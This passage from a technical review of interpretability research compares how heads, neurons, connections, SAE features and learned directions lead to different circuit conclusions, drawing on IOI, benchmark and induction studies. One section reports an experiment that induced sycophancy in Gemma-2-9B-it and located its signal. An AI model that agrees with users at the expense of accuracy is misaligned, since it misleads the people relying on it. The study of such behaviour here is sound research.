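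## Does the choice of unit change the conclusion?

Studies of heads usually leave every MLP layer in place, and neuron graphs leave out the heads. Two groups could therefore explain the same behavior in the same model differently, as has happened with indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues explained the task with 26 attention heads. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, let their search remove layers, heads and neurons, and concluded that MLP computation dominates the task.

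### Two accounts of IOI

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks for pieces of matrices, while Haider and colleagues train them for every attention layer, head, MLP layer and neuron at once. Haider and colleagues take the replacement activations from an altered prompt with a different right answer.

For IOI, this method removed 76% of the heads, half of the MLP layers and 74% of the MLP neurons, and the remaining circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one 95.8% of the time. Edge Pruning, an earlier method that removes connections between components, reached 95.2% but kept every MLP layer. The comparison is a little unfair to Edge Pruning, because a component counts as removed only if it has lost all its connections. Edge Pruning's circuit stayed closer to the full model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

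In layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, the new circuit keeps MLP neurons but no attention, so it excludes 8.6 and 8.10, two of the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The other two, in layer 7, may be enough, or training may have selected a combination of parts that can do the task in a way the full model normally doesn't. Either way, the result doesn't show that Wang and colleagues misidentified those heads. When Haider and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.2-1B, the late heads that remained had roles much like those in the original IOI circuit, while the early layers contributed mainly through MLPs.

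### Consistency and specificity

We can't tell from one circuit for one task whether its parts are particular to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also measured consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

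They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They built the circuits as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part affects the answer and kept the top 10%. Call this set $C_i$.
2. The task's circuit $S$ contains the parts that appear in at least half of these sets.
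3. Consistency is the average share of an example's set that the task circuit covers:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 90 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 60 points on average, the specificity gap is 30 points.

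They did all this with components (heads and whole MLP layers) and again with MLP neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, RelP and EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues used RelP for neuron circuits. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a part's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the answer's score, averaged over several points between the prompts.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
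|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern. A researcher who uses components would conclude that a model does a task in much the same way every time, but with parts it also needs for everything else. One who uses neurons would conclude that each task has its own parts, but few of them recur from one example to the next.

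### How much of this is about heads?

The component results are largely about MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 24 components. With EAP-IG, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Any two sets of 24 MLP layers chosen from 26 must share at least 22. Removing either set leaves the model with almost no MLP layers, so performance unsurprisingly drops equally on every task.

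In the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, most circuits contain more heads than MLP layers, and the specificity gap is still close to zero (between −0.6 and 2.7 points). But even these circuits include most of the MLP layers, because the models have so few. On average, an example's circuit contained 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the task, and 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. A cleaner test of heads would remove only the heads in each circuit.

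In Llama-3.2-3B, each of the six task circuits had roughly 30 to 45 heads. Seventeen components appeared in all six circuits, but only three of them were heads. One of the three is an attention sink, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. So most heads in a circuit are not needed for every task.

However, they don't seem to be strongly tied to one task either. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. These sets contained most of the heads in the larger circuits. For five of the six tasks, removing them hurt other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing its components cost it 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

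The neuron circuits provide even less evidence about heads because they contain no heads. This limitation may matter most for IOI, where removing the task's own neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

### Why finer units recur less

Low consistency isn't always a fault. Arora and colleagues found neurons that track the last digit of a sum. A neuron for answers ending in 7 matters for about one sum in ten, so it can't appear in half of the examples, however well it describes the model.

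SAE features have the same difficulty. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features of the residual stream:

| | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (average over tasks) | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task circuit | About 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

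The features were about as specific as neurons and needed a tenth as many units, but they were only slightly more consistent. Most of that improvement came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. The features were no more consistent with a larger dictionary on the three tasks that tested one.

On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. Averaging over examples therefore discarded the features that mattered most for the answer.

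A name mover doesn't have this problem, because the same head copies "Mary" in one sentence and "Kelly" in another. This is an advantage of heads, though the experiment doesn't measure it directly. The SAEs read the residual stream, which combines the outputs of heads and MLP layers, so the experiment doesn't directly compare heads with features of attention.

### Overlap may be real reuse

The specificity test assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. An induction head would fail it for a good reason, since many tasks involve continuing a pattern. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may reuse the same operations across tasks, and that this reuse might help them generalize.

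Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about colored objects. They found that the two circuits shared 78% of their heads and took this as evidence that the model uses a similar algorithm for both tasks. This is plausible, since both tasks involve picking one item out of several in the text.

But Li and Subramani also found large overlaps between tasks as different as addition and science questions. A component might appear in both circuits because it does the same useful operation in each, or because the model breaks down without it. The percentage of overlap can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to describe what the component does in each task, as Luger and colleagues tried to do with the answer-selection head.

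The overlap also depends on how researchers estimate importance. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

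The methods also lead to different conclusions about how much heads matter. In the Gemma models, 38–81% of the components in RelP's circuits were heads, and the average specificity gap rose to about 13 points. The gap stayed near zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where RelP also selected many heads, so the larger gap in Gemma may not be due to the number of heads. Removing RelP's component circuits also did only slightly more damage than removing random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP layers, so the circuits may have missed much of what the model needed.

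### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two different circuits in a model must be two different mechanisms. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The models had to do induction on repeated sequences of random words, where the rule is the same for rare and common words.

They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. To find circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic method that tests connections between components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the predictions. They obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models, five conditions and three fresh sets of words for each.

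Circuits from different word-frequency bands were almost as similar as circuits from the same band, with average Jaccard indices of 0.366 and 0.385. Even two circuits from the same band shared only a little over half of their connections. Accuracy varied more, which at first suggested that the models treat rare and common words differently. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarer bands averaged 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the more common bands averaged only 71.7% on rarer words.

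Makou and colleagues then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. If the extra connections were specialized, they should help mainly with the words that ACDC had used to find them. But they improved accuracy on other words almost as much, with gains ranging from 81% of the gain on the original words in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Adding the same number of random connections gave a boost of only 1–3%.

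Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things. In the four larger models, rarer words tended to give larger circuits, which could explain why those circuits transferred better. In the same models, the connections common to most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers drew new words from a band, only 1–2% of the connections specific to that band reappeared.

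To check that their method could detect different computations, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorized answer. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the method correctly found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that transferred well between bands.

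These results are encouraging for the usual account of induction in terms of heads, even though the full list of connections changed across conditions. Of the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, 85–100% were common to all conditions, while connections specific to one band disproportionately involved attention sinks and heads with diffuse attention.

However, the study didn't look for differences between signals inside a head. Franco and colleagues found that name mover head 9.9 attends to the right name for different reasons depending on the order of the names. Comparing connections between whole components could miss this difference.

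### Heads or connections?

A list of heads also makes a weaker claim than a list of connections. Suppose a circuit includes a connection from head A to head B. Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing it:

- **Edge-level evaluation** keeps the connection from A to B and ablates A's connections to everything else, unless they are in the circuit too.
- **Source-level evaluation** keeps all of A's outgoing connections as soon as one of them is in the circuit.

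The difference can be large. Pythia-1.4b has about 80,600 possible connections among roughly 400 components, or about 200 leaving each component on average. ACDC kept 2.8% of them, or between five and six per component. If ACDC kept at least one connection leaving a component, source-level evaluation would restore all the others leaving it.

Makou and colleagues found that testing circuits at the level of heads rather than edges, the connections between heads, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Gaps that large presumably come from partial circuits, such as the connections common to all conditions, because the complete circuits already did well at the edge level. A high score on a test of which heads matter doesn't show that the circuit also captures how those heads communicate.

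### A common benchmark

Most studies use their own tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell whether a new unit is better or was just tested on something easier. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with two tracks that compares many methods on the same four models and the same set of tasks, which includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The circuit track tests whether a method can find the components or connections that matter most. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

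$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the original and altered prompts, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Since one circuit size could favor one method, the benchmark tests circuits $C_k$ that keep different shares $k$ of the connections. One of its two scores averages the distance from perfect faithfulness:

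$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A lower score is better. The other score, CPR, averages $f(C_k)$ itself and is higher for circuits that favor the right answer, even if they favor it more strongly than the full model does.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, selecting individual connections gave a CMD of 0.03, selecting whole components with the same kind of attribution gave 0.38, and random selection gave 0.75. Mueller and colleagues point out that components are at a disadvantage here, because including one counts as including all its outgoing connections. The ranking can reverse under the other score, CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, selecting components gave a CPR of 1.87, while selecting connections with the strongest general-purpose method gave 1.05.

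In the shared task, other researchers tried to improve on the benchmark's results. Combining the scores of several methods often helped, and so did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. No method was best on both metrics.

### Which units contain a known variable?

In the second track of MIB, researchers start from a variable they think the model uses and look for where the model represents it. In "17 + 25", for example, the variable could be whether to carry a one. They replace the part of an activation that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

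Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing that part. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions that make the swap work, using examples of what should happen. The other methods learn which of the existing dimensions or SAE features to swap, or swap the whole vector. These are average success rates across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B:

| What they swap | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city |
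|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% | 58% |
| Selected dimensions | 66% | 53% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 50% |
| The whole vector | 46% | 47% |

Across the benchmark, SAE features generally did no better than ordinary dimensions, which are labeled "neurons" even when they aren't in an MLP layer. The method can select many dimensions together, so this result doesn't show that a single dimension of the residual stream is a meaningful unit. DAS has the same advantage as the hand-built dictionary for IOI because its directions are built for the variable in question. The benchmark doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal a variable nobody had thought of.

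These tests used the residual stream. The only test on the outputs of heads involved the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which carry information about both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Here the score is the squared error in predicting how a swap changes the model's preference between the names, so lower is better:

| What they swap | Error for position | Error for identity |
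|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected dimensions of the heads | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Directions learned by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The best division into whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. Heads can partly separate the two signals, but parts of heads separate them better, especially for identity. The test didn't include an SAE, so it doesn't show how attention features would compare.

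The shared task received no new entries for IOI, but one team improved on DAS elsewhere by adding nonlinear functions. In Llama-3.1, this raised the average success rate for the country of a city from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables the model doesn't contain. A better score could therefore reflect what the method has learned rather than what the model uses.

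### A compact signal with no head of its own

A behavior can also look localized in one kind of unit and spread out in another. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, with system prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They compared its activations with those under a neutral prompt.

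To test directions, they took the average change that each system prompt caused in the residual stream, kept only the part along eight directions, and added it to a neutral run. To test heads, they ablated each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers and looked for heads that mattered more for one kind of sycophancy than for the others:

| Kind of sycophancy | Share of the behavioral change that eight directions recovered | Heads that mattered selectively |
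|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 | 26 |
| Approval-seeking | 0.98 | 0 |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 | 0 |

Approval-seeking has the most compact signal, but none of the tested heads is dedicated to it. Someone who studied only heads would have identified warmth as the localized behavior, rather than approval-seeking, which they would have identified from directions alone. A signal can be easy to find in the residual stream even if many general-purpose components contribute to it.

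The contrast between directions and heads depends partly on the tests. Jain and colleagues added directions to the model but removed heads from it. When they removed the directions, the effect was under 7% of that of zeroing the whole layer, so the eight directions are enough to produce the behavior but apparently not necessary for it. All three kinds of sycophancy also share one strong direction, so the 0.98 doesn't mean that the eight directions are specific to approval-seeking. Removing the most important heads for warmth together also had a small effect, less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the layer. A dedicated head for approval-seeking could still exist in a layer the researchers didn't test.

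### What each unit tends to show and hide

These are tendencies, and the scoring method or the kind of ablation can change the result as much as the unit does.

| Unit | Tends to show | Tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Where information moves, and rules that apply to many different words | Separate signals inside one head, and what MLP layers compute |
| Heads and whole MLP layers together | Parts that matter on nearly every example of a task | What distinguishes one task from another, since most circuits include many of the same MLP layers |
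| Connections between components | Which routes are enough to produce a behavior | Whether a different set of connections would work equally well |
| MLP neurons | Parts that matter for a particular task or input | The heads that move information, and rules that involve different neurons on each example |
| SAE features of the residual stream | Much the same as neurons, with fewer units | Which components wrote a feature, and rules that cover many features |
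| Directions learned for a known variable | Where the model represents something researchers already have in mind | Variables nobody looked for, and the components that compute them |
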